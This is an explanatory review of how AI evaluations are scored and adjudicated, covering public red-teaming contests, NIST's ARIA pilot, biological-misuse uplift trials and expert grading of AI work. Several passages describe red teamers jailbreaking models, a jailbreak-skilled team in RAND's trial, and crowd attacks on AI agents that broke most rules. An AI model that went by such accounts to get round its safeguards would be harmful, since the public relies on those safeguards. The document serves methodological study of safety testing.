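*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the second event's attention to process and rigour a step in the right direction. The event's evidence was good enough for finding and fixing a flaw in the system's documentation. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The model card could be read as supporting that use, and the developers amended it to exclude legal advice.

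### Appeals and second chances

Participants in 2024 could discuss a rejection with the panel face to face. Volunteer ombudspeople took the participant's side in these discussions, and participants could revise and resubmit their reports. One security engineer first submitted single prompts, complained when the panel rejected them, and eventually won $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe the event would have failed without this personal contact.

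Another contest, the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, takes the opposite approach. Two of three judges must approve a submission. GSMA can replace judges or change the criteria without notice, and its decisions are final. The majority vote protects participants from one eccentric judge, but they have no remedy if two judges make the same mistake.

Appeals make rulings fairer to participants, but they can make a success rate less accurate, because only people with rejected submissions have a reason to appeal. Suppose that 40 of 100 submissions deserve acceptance and judges get 10 per cent of each kind wrong. They reject 4 good submissions and accept 6 bad ones, so they accept 42 in total. If appeals then reverse the 4 wrong rejections, the number of wrong rulings falls from 10 to 6, but the acceptance rate rises to 46 per cent, further from the true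 40 per cent. An organiser who wants to publish a rate should also have somebody recheck a sample of the accepted submissions.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to combine red teaming with other evidence about how AI systems perform. In its pilot, ARIA 0.1, five organisations submitted seven applications for testing (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The three tasks were to discuss TV series without revealing spoilers, plan meals around a user's diet, and plan travel without inventing facts.

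The tasks stood in for more serious risks. In the instructions that NIST (2025) published with the pilot report, TV spoilers represent private, proprietary or dangerous information, and meal planning represents risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. Using these substitutes makes testing safe and cheap, but their validity needs separate evidence, since a chatbot that withholds TV spoilers might still reveal somebody's address.

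NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- **Model testing** used a short script of fixed prompts, with three for TV, five for travel and eight for meals.
- **Red teaming** asked people to break the application's guardrails, the rules about what it may and may not tell users.
- **Field testing** asked people to use the application for a purpose of their own, such as planning a trip.

An application violated a guardrail if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. An application that refused every question would therefore do badly, although it would count as safe in many red-team exercises.

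NIST then used only human annotators to judge the transcripts. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues, and four of them handled the questions about risk. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* describes a process of training, feedback and calibration, followed by a second review for quality.

Annotators found guardrail violations less often in the calibrated set than in the uncalibrated set. The uncalibrated set has 185 rulings of "yes, violated" and 445 of "no", so 29 per cent of the definite rulings were "yes". In another 111 cases the annotator could not tell. The calibrated set has 49 "yes" and 218 "no" rulings, or 18 per cent "yes". If the two sets contain a similar mix of dialogues, calibration reduced the violation rate by more than a third, but the calibrated set is much smaller and its mix may differ. NIST's summary of the annotations gives these counts without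 an agreement coefficient, although the risk annotations average nearly two per dialogue.

### How a measurement tree produces a score

ARIA combines the judgements in a measurement tree (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Branching Out*). The leaves are individual answers from annotators and testers, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. Where branches meet, a stated rule summarises their values, and the trunk is a single score. A reader can trace a high score back to the questions that produced it.

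In the pilot, the tree first combines all the answers to each question. It then combines the questions into one score for the annotators and one for the testers, averages those two scores for red teaming and again for field testing, and finally takes the highest result from the three kinds of testing:

score = max(M, (Rₐ + Rₜ)/2, (Fₐ + Fₜ)/2)

Greenberg and colleagues present trees for three applications, with the scores below. M is the annotators' score for model testing. R stands for red teaming and F for field testing, with the subscript a for annotators' scores and t for testers' scores.

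| Source of the judgement | Travel | TV | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, red teamers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Final score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

For the TV application, red teaming averages 3.55 and field testing 4.29, so the final score is 4.29.

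Taking the maximum is cautious because good results in one kind of test cannot offset bad results in another. However, the score can then depend on the test with the least evidence. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted prompts, which a single engineer typically ran, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high values there come from small samples. Without model testing, the meal planner's score would be 3.39.

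The choice between a mean and a median also affects the score. Field testers' answers to five questions about the TV application gave scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00. The pilot used the median, 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered the field-testing result to 3.46 and the final score from 4.29 to 3.55. Neither choice is wrong, but an outsider can at least do this calculation from a measurement tree, which is not possible with most published attack success rates.

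### Where annotators and testers differed

Annotators saw more risk than testers in five of the six comparisons in the table. The exception is field testing of the TV application, where testers gave a score of 5.00 and annotators 3.58. A 5.00 on the converted scale corresponds to the middle answer on the seven-point questionnaire, so the typical tester was neutral about how helpful, complete and satisfying the application was. Greenberg and colleagues suggest instead that users may have been dissatisfied or noticed problems.

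Much of the difference arises because the two groups answered different questions. For example, only annotators judged whether the application's replies contained superfluous information. In field testing, that question scored 7.41 for the travel planner and 7.42 for each of the other two applications. It seems unlikely that three different applications padded their replies to almost exactly the same degree. The question adds 0.6 to 0.7 points to each annotator score in field testing, but it is probably a poor measure of how the applications differ.

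Questions about guardrails allow a closer comparison. When asked whether the TV application had revealed spoilers, field testers gave the lowest possible risk score, 0.00, while annotators scored guardrail violations at 3.26. Somebody who hasn't watched a series may not recognise a spoiler, which would make the annotators better judges, but only the tester knows whether a spoiler would have ruined the series for them. Annotators also counted information that the application wrongly withheld, which was not part of the testers' question.

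Red teamers also reported how many of their attacks had worked. Their answers gave risk scores of 1.98 for travel, 3.13 for TV and 1.89 for meals, about half the annotators' scores for guardrail violations in the same sessions (3.87, 5.40 and 4.24). This is surprising if one expects attackers to exaggerate, but the two groups may have counted differently. An attacker who succeeds once in ten attempts has a low success rate, but an annotator who reads the whole dialogue will find a violation. NIST also asked red teamers in its questionnaire whether it was obvious when an attack had worked, which would be a useful question for other organisers to include.

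### What the pilot cannot show

NIST says the three applications cannot be meaningfully compared because each had a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty and that the pilot cannot rank models. They list formal validation of the scoring instrument as future work. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes, so a company could not properly cite a low score as proof that its product is safe.

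The pilot's scores are supposed to measure "validity and reliability", which here means how dependably an application does its job. One weakness is that NIST matched the questions to this construct only after the testing was over, when annotators and testers had already answered them. NIST plans to do the matching during the design of future evaluations.

NIST's publication search page lists a follow-up, the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated September 2026. The manual sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation, which should make it easier for another team to run one. However, a planning manual provides no evidence about whether a second run would give the same scores.

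### How volunteers and prizes affect the success rate

People who volunteer for a public exercise are an unusual group. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, 495 of the more than 30,000 hackers at DEF CON in 2024 took part. Results were uneven even among participants. One security engineer earned nearly a third of all the money paid. In 2023, graders accepted 81 per cent of the three winners' submissions (58 of 72), compared with 42 per cent of everybody else's.

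Volunteers also bring their own interests. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant in 2023 who wanted to see how students in Oklahoma could use chatbots to handle conflicts over the teaching of history. He may well have tested something the organisers would not have thought of, which is a good reason to invite the public. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* describes another aim of public participation, making people more aware of how these systems might fail. An exercise can achieve both aims without producing a usable success rate.

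How participants divide their attempts between challenges can greatly change a model's overall failure rate. A model might fail on 60 per cent of attempts at an easy challenge and 10 per cent of attempts at a hard one. If four-fifths of attempts are at the easy challenge, its overall failure rate is 50 per cent. If a bigger prize for the hard challenge reverses the proportions, the same model's rate is 20 per cent.

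Participants also improve during the event. The security engineer learned from the panel how to demonstrate a systematic failure, so his later reports were better than his earlier ones. A rise in the acceptance rate from one day to the next could reflect this learning, a change in the criteria or both.

Some comparisons within one event are easier to defend. The 2023 organisers assigned models at random, so strong attackers could not all pick the same model, and a large gap in success between two models would be some evidence of a real difference. Random assignment doesn't help compare the 2023 models with the next year's, because different people will attack those, with knowledge of the tricks used in 2023.

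Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a much larger competition in 2025, in which people attacked AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending messages or making payments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents, of which more than 60,000, or about 3 per cent, succeeded. The researchers then collected some of the most effective attacks into a test set and tried them on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. The 3 per cent figure includes every clumsy or exploratory attempt by the crowd, while the second result shows what an attacker can do starting with the crowd's best attacks. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent should pay more attention to the second result, because successful attacks spread to other attackers.

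Organisers have answered some of these objections. McGregor and colleagues point out that their software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not hide failed attempts. Spot checks caught some people whose arguments didn't match their data. For future events, they propose a tool that lets participants label the model's outputs themselves, which they call the most powerful single improvement, and a reputation system that filters out people with a poor record. The reputation system would save adjudicators a lot of work, but it would also change who takes part and therefore the success rate.

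### What practitioners are trying to do

Attacks from public exercises can end up in datasets that other people use to test models, so the volunteers' choices can affect tests long after the event. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with red-team datasets. Twelve had created their own data and ten had reused somebody else's. Those who reuse a dataset without revising it also inherit its categories and its assumptions about harm.

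Twenty of the 22 practitioners described red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They cared more about attack success rate, coverage and diversity than about having correct labels fixed in advance. The other two, who had a background in language processing, treated it as a problem of detecting inappropriate content, which they could score against predefined labels. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners' ideas of risk tend to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user.

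The search view suits a contest with prizes, where the aim is to find as many successful attacks as possible. It is a poor basis for a success rate, because a better search finds more failures in the same model and because any search needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Four interviewees noted that many prompts may differ by only a few words, so searching for coverage without diversity may collect near-duplicates.

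The sample leans heavily towards universities. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, partly because most of the invited industry practitioners did not take part. All 22 had a background in computer science. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the people who publish red-team datasets than about the teams that test commercial models before release.

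## Biological misuse trials graded by experts or by laboratory outcomes

Some AI developers and governments worry that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so researchers run uplift trials with substitute tasks. In some trials, participants write plans or answers, which experts grade. In others, participants attempt harmless laboratory tasks, and instruments measure whether they succeed.

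### RAND's expert panel

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial at RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack, with three teams in each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

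Eight experts graded the plans, four on biology and four on security. They scored feasibility in their own field from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND then combined the two fields into a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that is weak in one field. A plan with two scores of 3 gets 3.0, while a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2. A simple average of the two scores gives the same gap between teams with and without AI, so the choice of formula did not affect the main result.

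The panel used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer, hear each other's reasons and answer again. Each expert first scored the plans alone. At a two-day meeting, the experts who had given a plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, in that order, and the others added anything new. Everyone then submitted a final score, so they did not have to reach full agreement.

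Mouton and colleagues say that the experts mostly agreed from the start and that discussion changed the scores only modestly. But they report that formal adjudication was associated with an average drop in score of more than half a point, more than twice the gap between teams with and without AI. If every plan lost the same amount, the comparison between teams would be unaffected, but the scores themselves clearly depend on the procedure. A panel that heard from the highest scorer first might have given higher scores. Half of the experts came from RAND or Gryphon Scientific, the two organisations whose staff made up the teams.

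| Scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with AI averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the teams without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64).

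### What twelve teams could have detected

According to Mouton and colleagues, the trial could have detected a change of about 1.0 points. That is roughly the smallest observed gap that would have been statistically significant. If AI truly improved plans by one point, the observed gap would fall below that threshold about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detection would require a true improvement of about 1.4 points.

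From the scores in the table, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would raise the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, past the point where RAND's scale changes from "untenable" to "problematic". The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit, but it does not rule out one that a government would care about. Mouton and colleagues estimate that the sample would have to be ten times as large for a gap of 0.22 to be significant. The usual formula gives about 16 times, or nearly 200 teams.

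Hiring more experts would not have solved this problem, because there would still be only 12 plans, and the scores of the teams with AI ranged from 1.98 to 5.11.

The models' safeguards also limit what the trial can show. Teams with model A complained that it refused many of their questions, and some went back to Google. The result applies to these models with their safeguards on, used by people who often could not get around them. RAND did not test a model without safeguards, which might have helped more.

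### The team that scored nearly double

RAND assigned three extra teams to the third scenario, all with AI. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. RAND added the third, called the black cell, after seeing other teams struggle with the safeguards. Its members were skilled at jailbreaking but had no biological or operational background. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 and nearly double the average of 2.81 for the two ordinary teams with AI in that scenario.

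The comparison is not quite fair. The black cell finished late, so only four experts graded its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that had lowered the other scores. If discussion had also lowered its score by half a point, the score would have been 4.74, 1.7 times the ordinary teams' average and below the best plan from the second scenario.

Judging from the chat logs and the members' own accounts, neither jailbreaking nor the model appeared to explain the black cell's success. Its members had read the academic literature carefully. Mouton and colleagues conclude that a team's composition appeared to matter more than its access to a model.

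The large spread among the ordinary teams fits that conclusion, but the extra teams are weak evidence for it. There were only three, RAND chose them for their backgrounds, and they all worked on one scenario. The black cell also outscored teams with more relevant experience, so the difference may have come from hard work rather than qualifications or experience.

### OpenAI's trial and its significance threshold

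OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with more participants and much shorter tasks. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version, so the trial cannot show whether experts benefit more than students from the same model.

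Each participant answered five questions about different stages of making a biological threat, spending about 20 to 30 minutes on each. Gryphon Scientific wrote a detailed rubric for each question. One specialist used these rubrics to score the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second specialist confirmed the scores, and an AI model also checked them.

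A participant who missed a basic step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it, because the mistake would have stopped a real project. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) points out that a participant who made one early mistake could score about the same as one who got nothing right. The rule is reasonable for judging whether a plan would work, but it can hide improvement in the later steps.

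Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. OpenAI suggests that the gain in completeness may be partly due to language models producing long answers, while people who search the internet don't write down everything they find. Hiding the participant's group from the grader does not remove this effect, because the extra detail is in the answer itself.

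OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. This correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, because running many tests will probably produce some significant results by chance. Five measures, five questions and two groups make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, a result needed a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure.

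Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction was inappropriate and understated the risk. He argued that one test could answer the trial's one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He also noted that on each of the five questions, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads (a 1 in 32 chance). On one question, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of 25 without it.

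Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural thing to test, but the result would be more convincing if OpenAI had named that test as the main one in advance. Choosing it after seeing the data raises the risk of a false positive, which the correction is meant to reduce. His other two arguments are weaker. The same people answered all five questions, so the results, unlike coin tosses, are not independent. If GPT-4 had no effect, five high scores would still split at least 4 to 1 in its favour about 17 per cent of the time.

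OpenAI argues that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, whereas in safety work missing a danger may be far worse. It also says that nobody yet knows how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Agreeing on the correct statistical test would therefore not settle whether an increase of 0.88 points is worrying. OpenAI chose a score of 8 as its threshold for concern, but only a 10 means the task was completed successfully.

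### Success measured in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured participants' performance in the laboratory instead of relying on expert opinion. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that used harmless materials to model parts of a more dangerous process. They received safety training and a list of objectives, but no instructions on how to achieve them. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

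Instruments measured most of the results, for example by counting living cells, and nobody had to predict whether a plan would work. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both groups before testing them, so the testers did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did, so there was no sign of a benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it (p = 0.059).

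Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap in that task was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately, whereas OpenAI did correct for multiple tests. With a Bonferroni correction, this result would not have been significant either.

People still had to decide what counted as success. After the trial, the researchers cut the threshold for one core task to a fifth of its original value because the materials they supplied made the original unrealistic. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one side, but the completion rates depend on that decision however precise the instruments were.

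An objective measurement can also be a poor guide to the danger. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately. They warn that the results do not show whether anyone could complete a whole project alone.

### Power lost to a difficult task

Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial that 18.8 per cent of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The true rates were so low that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, about nine or ten people in the AI group would have finished instead of five, and the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting that. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. By the researchers' planning formula, a 90 per cent chance of detecting doubled odds would require about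 440 people in each group.

A score from 1 to 10 can register a small improvement in a bad plan, but a pass-or-fail outcome does not distinguish somebody who nearly finished from somebody who never started. The researchers therefore also recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. These steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that allows for this, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

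After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers also fitted a model combining all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from a moderate disadvantage to a substantial benefit. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful, because it suggests that these models did not make novices several times more likely to succeed at tasks of this kind.

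The trial also provides a rare check on expert judgement. Before the results were known, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27 per cent with it. They overestimated the success of both groups and predicted a large benefit that did not appear. Participants' opinions about whether AI helped were also unreliable. Between the second and eighth weeks, those without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those with it became less confident that it did.

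AI appeared to help novices much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the laboratory estimate's interval. The two trials had different participants and tasks, so the gap does not measure how much harder laboratory work is. But in Zhang's study, AI alone often beat the novices who were using it. A novice can copy a correct answer from the model on a computer-based task, but somebody still has to carry out the work in a laboratory.

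### Old models and faster grading

Participants spent more than 22,000 hours on the laboratory trial, compared with about 300 on OpenAI's. The laboratory trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and participants got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not be appropriate for the worst case with frontier models. It is even less appropriate now, but if novices struggle mainly with manual skill, the ratio between groups may change more slowly than the models do.

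Automated grading can give faster results, but on a narrower question. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI grader, built at RAND, that scores models' instructions for common laboratory techniques. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the 11 models tested. Preliminary checks suggested that the grader matched human experts who used the same rubrics. Persaud and colleagues call for a more rigorous test of its accuracy and say that the rubrics need work, for example on how to score steps in the wrong order.

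A grader that matched the experts would be a cheap replacement for them, but it would repeat their mistakes about what works in practice, as AI judges in other fields do. The scores also correlated with the models' general reasoning ability, which could mean that models that reason better write better instructions, or that the grader gives clear writing higher scores. Testing a sample of the instructions in a laboratory would help distinguish these explanations. Although this method was faster, both of the top models were already more than a year old when RAND published the results in June 2025.

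### From expert opinion to a threshold decision

A developer has to decide what safeguards a model needs before releasing it, and cannot wait eight weeks for each laboratory trial. Anthropic explains these decisions in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop new weapons.

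In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5, and later about Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty".

*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a graded trial in which people wrote virology protocols. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of Mythos Preview.

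These numbers can be used to compare models, but they are not enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Somebody must still judge how many critical failures a real team would notice and fix, because a plan with one undetectable failure may be less dangerous than a plan with four obvious ones.

CB-2 depends even more on opinion. MCNAIR's independent *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that most of Anthropic's decision rests on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. In those exercises, the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. A laboratory test is hardly an option because it would involve making a new weapon.

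According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, most experts thought that Mythos 5.1 could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some rated it higher, as a "knowledgeable specialist", and none considered it a world-leading expert. If CB-2 requires something close to a world-leading expert, this disagreement did not affect the verdict. It would matter much more for a slightly better model that some experts rated above the threshold and others below it. Independent ratings from a second panel would show how reproducible the decision is.

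When evaluators judge a model by what it failed to do, their verdict also depends on who was using it, as the black cell's score suggests. Choosing strong red teamers helps, but the developer usually chooses them. Walsh warns that people will perceive a conflict of interest when AI companies fund the studies used to judge their own models.

Anthropic's safeguards did not depend entirely on the experts' verdict, so they would still be in place if the experts were slightly wrong about CB-2. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of Mythos 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

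## Expert grading of professional, research and military planning work

Specialists also grade AI systems' work in less dangerous fields, such as accounting, programming and mathematics. Evaluators in these fields can check how strict the specialists are by asking them to grade human work too. If experts accept 30 per cent of an AI system's work, the system is far behind people if the same experts accept 95 per cent of human work, but much closer if they accept only 40 per cent.

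### Professional tasks compared in pairs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task comes with the document, spreadsheet or other product that an expert made for it. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks and recruited people in the relevant occupations to grade AI systems' work on them.

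The graders saw the request and two or more unlabelled products, and ranked them by overall quality. OpenAI collected three attempts by each model at each task and had three people compare each attempt with the expert's product, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. The paper also says that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", but doesn't explain how this fits with that figure. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50 per cent. If two professionals were equally good and 10 per cent of their comparisons ended in ties, each would win or tie 55 per cent of the time.

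The grading was only partly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who noticed these signs could have let strong views about AI affect the grades.

Two experts gave the same verdict 71 per cent of the time. If they chose between only two verdicts and used each equally often, kappa would be 0.42, slightly below the 0.49 for merged scores in Anthropic's red-team exercise. At this level of agreement, a single verdict on a single task is unreliable, but a win rate averaged over 1,980 comparisons is less affected.

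OpenAI also had other experts regrade a sample of the comparisons that its own model GPT-5 had lost. In 23 per cent of these second ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work to the human's. GPT-5's original win rate was 39 per cent. If all its other comparisons were losses and 23 per cent of them were reversed, the rate would rise to 53 per cent. If second graders also reversed 23 per cent of the wins, it would rise only to 44 per cent. OpenAI reports no second grading of the wins, so the 23 per cent is useful as a measure of disagreement but not for correcting the win rate.

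Averaging does not remove preferences that the graders share. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when OpenAI instructed it to check its formatting and avoid wordiness. Layout is reasonable to grade because clients care about it, but someone who mainly needs correct calculations might prefer GPT-5, which came second.

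A win rate also treats all losses alike. The second group of experts most often called GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29 per cent of it bad or catastrophic, including about 3 per cent that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. An employer would want that 3 per cent reported separately, since one dangerous mistake can do more harm than many minor flaws.

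OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading. Some later work on the same tasks uses AI judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its judge, and in a check with two other AI judges, pairs of judges agreed on 72 to 77 per cent of verdicts. That is slightly higher than the agreement between human experts, but AI judges can agree because they share a preference. A higher win rate from an AI judge is therefore not good evidence that models have improved since expert grading produced a win rate of 47.6 per cent.

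### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI system a real problem from an open-source project and automatically runs the project's tests on its solution. But the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to include, may reject code that passes, so automated tests may not remove the need for a human adjudicator.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written code changes (patches). The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the automated tests. The maintainers reviewed them as they would any other contribution, except that they ignored missing tests and could not run the project's usual automatic checks. They did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

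METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 per cent. On average they thought the patches were 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches. Standards may also have changed since the projects accepted the patches.

To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across the five models, the adjusted approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. Some rejected patches were only untidy, but others did not solve the problem or broke something else.

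Dividing by 0.68 applies the earlier correction for adjudicator error, with a true-positive rate of 0.68 and a false-positive rate of zero. This assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never approve a bad patch. If they approved 10 per cent of bad patches, a reported 34 per cent would be corrected to 41 per cent instead of 50.

The 68 per cent is also a rough estimate. With 47 patches, its 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a model with 34 per cent approval could have an adjusted rate from 42 to 62 per cent. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study cannot show how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch.

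Even so, the human patches make the study much more informative. Maintainers turned down about two-thirds of the AI patches that passed the tests, and without the human patches for comparison, a reader might blame the AI for all of those rejections. METR's earlier study had no such baseline. METR staff reviewed one model's solutions to 18 tasks, knowing that AI had written the code. Those tasks were also much larger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the two studies do not show a trend.

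Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that the tests attached to a patch often check for one particular solution and may fail another that works equally well. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 of the patches that had failed, which covered 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one problem. In this sample, the tests passed far more unacceptable patches than they failed valid ones.

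The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again, so the rejections do not show that AI systems are unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

### Research graded by people who had already answered the question

No automated test can determine whether a research paper is worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the main research question from a paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not find the answer online. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

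The two questions came from papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering and wrote a complete paper. The authors scored the agent's paper on personas 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and its paper on detecting changed data 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

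The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, were coauthors of the study that reported the grades, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Each paper received a single overall score, so the study has no measure of agreement between graders.

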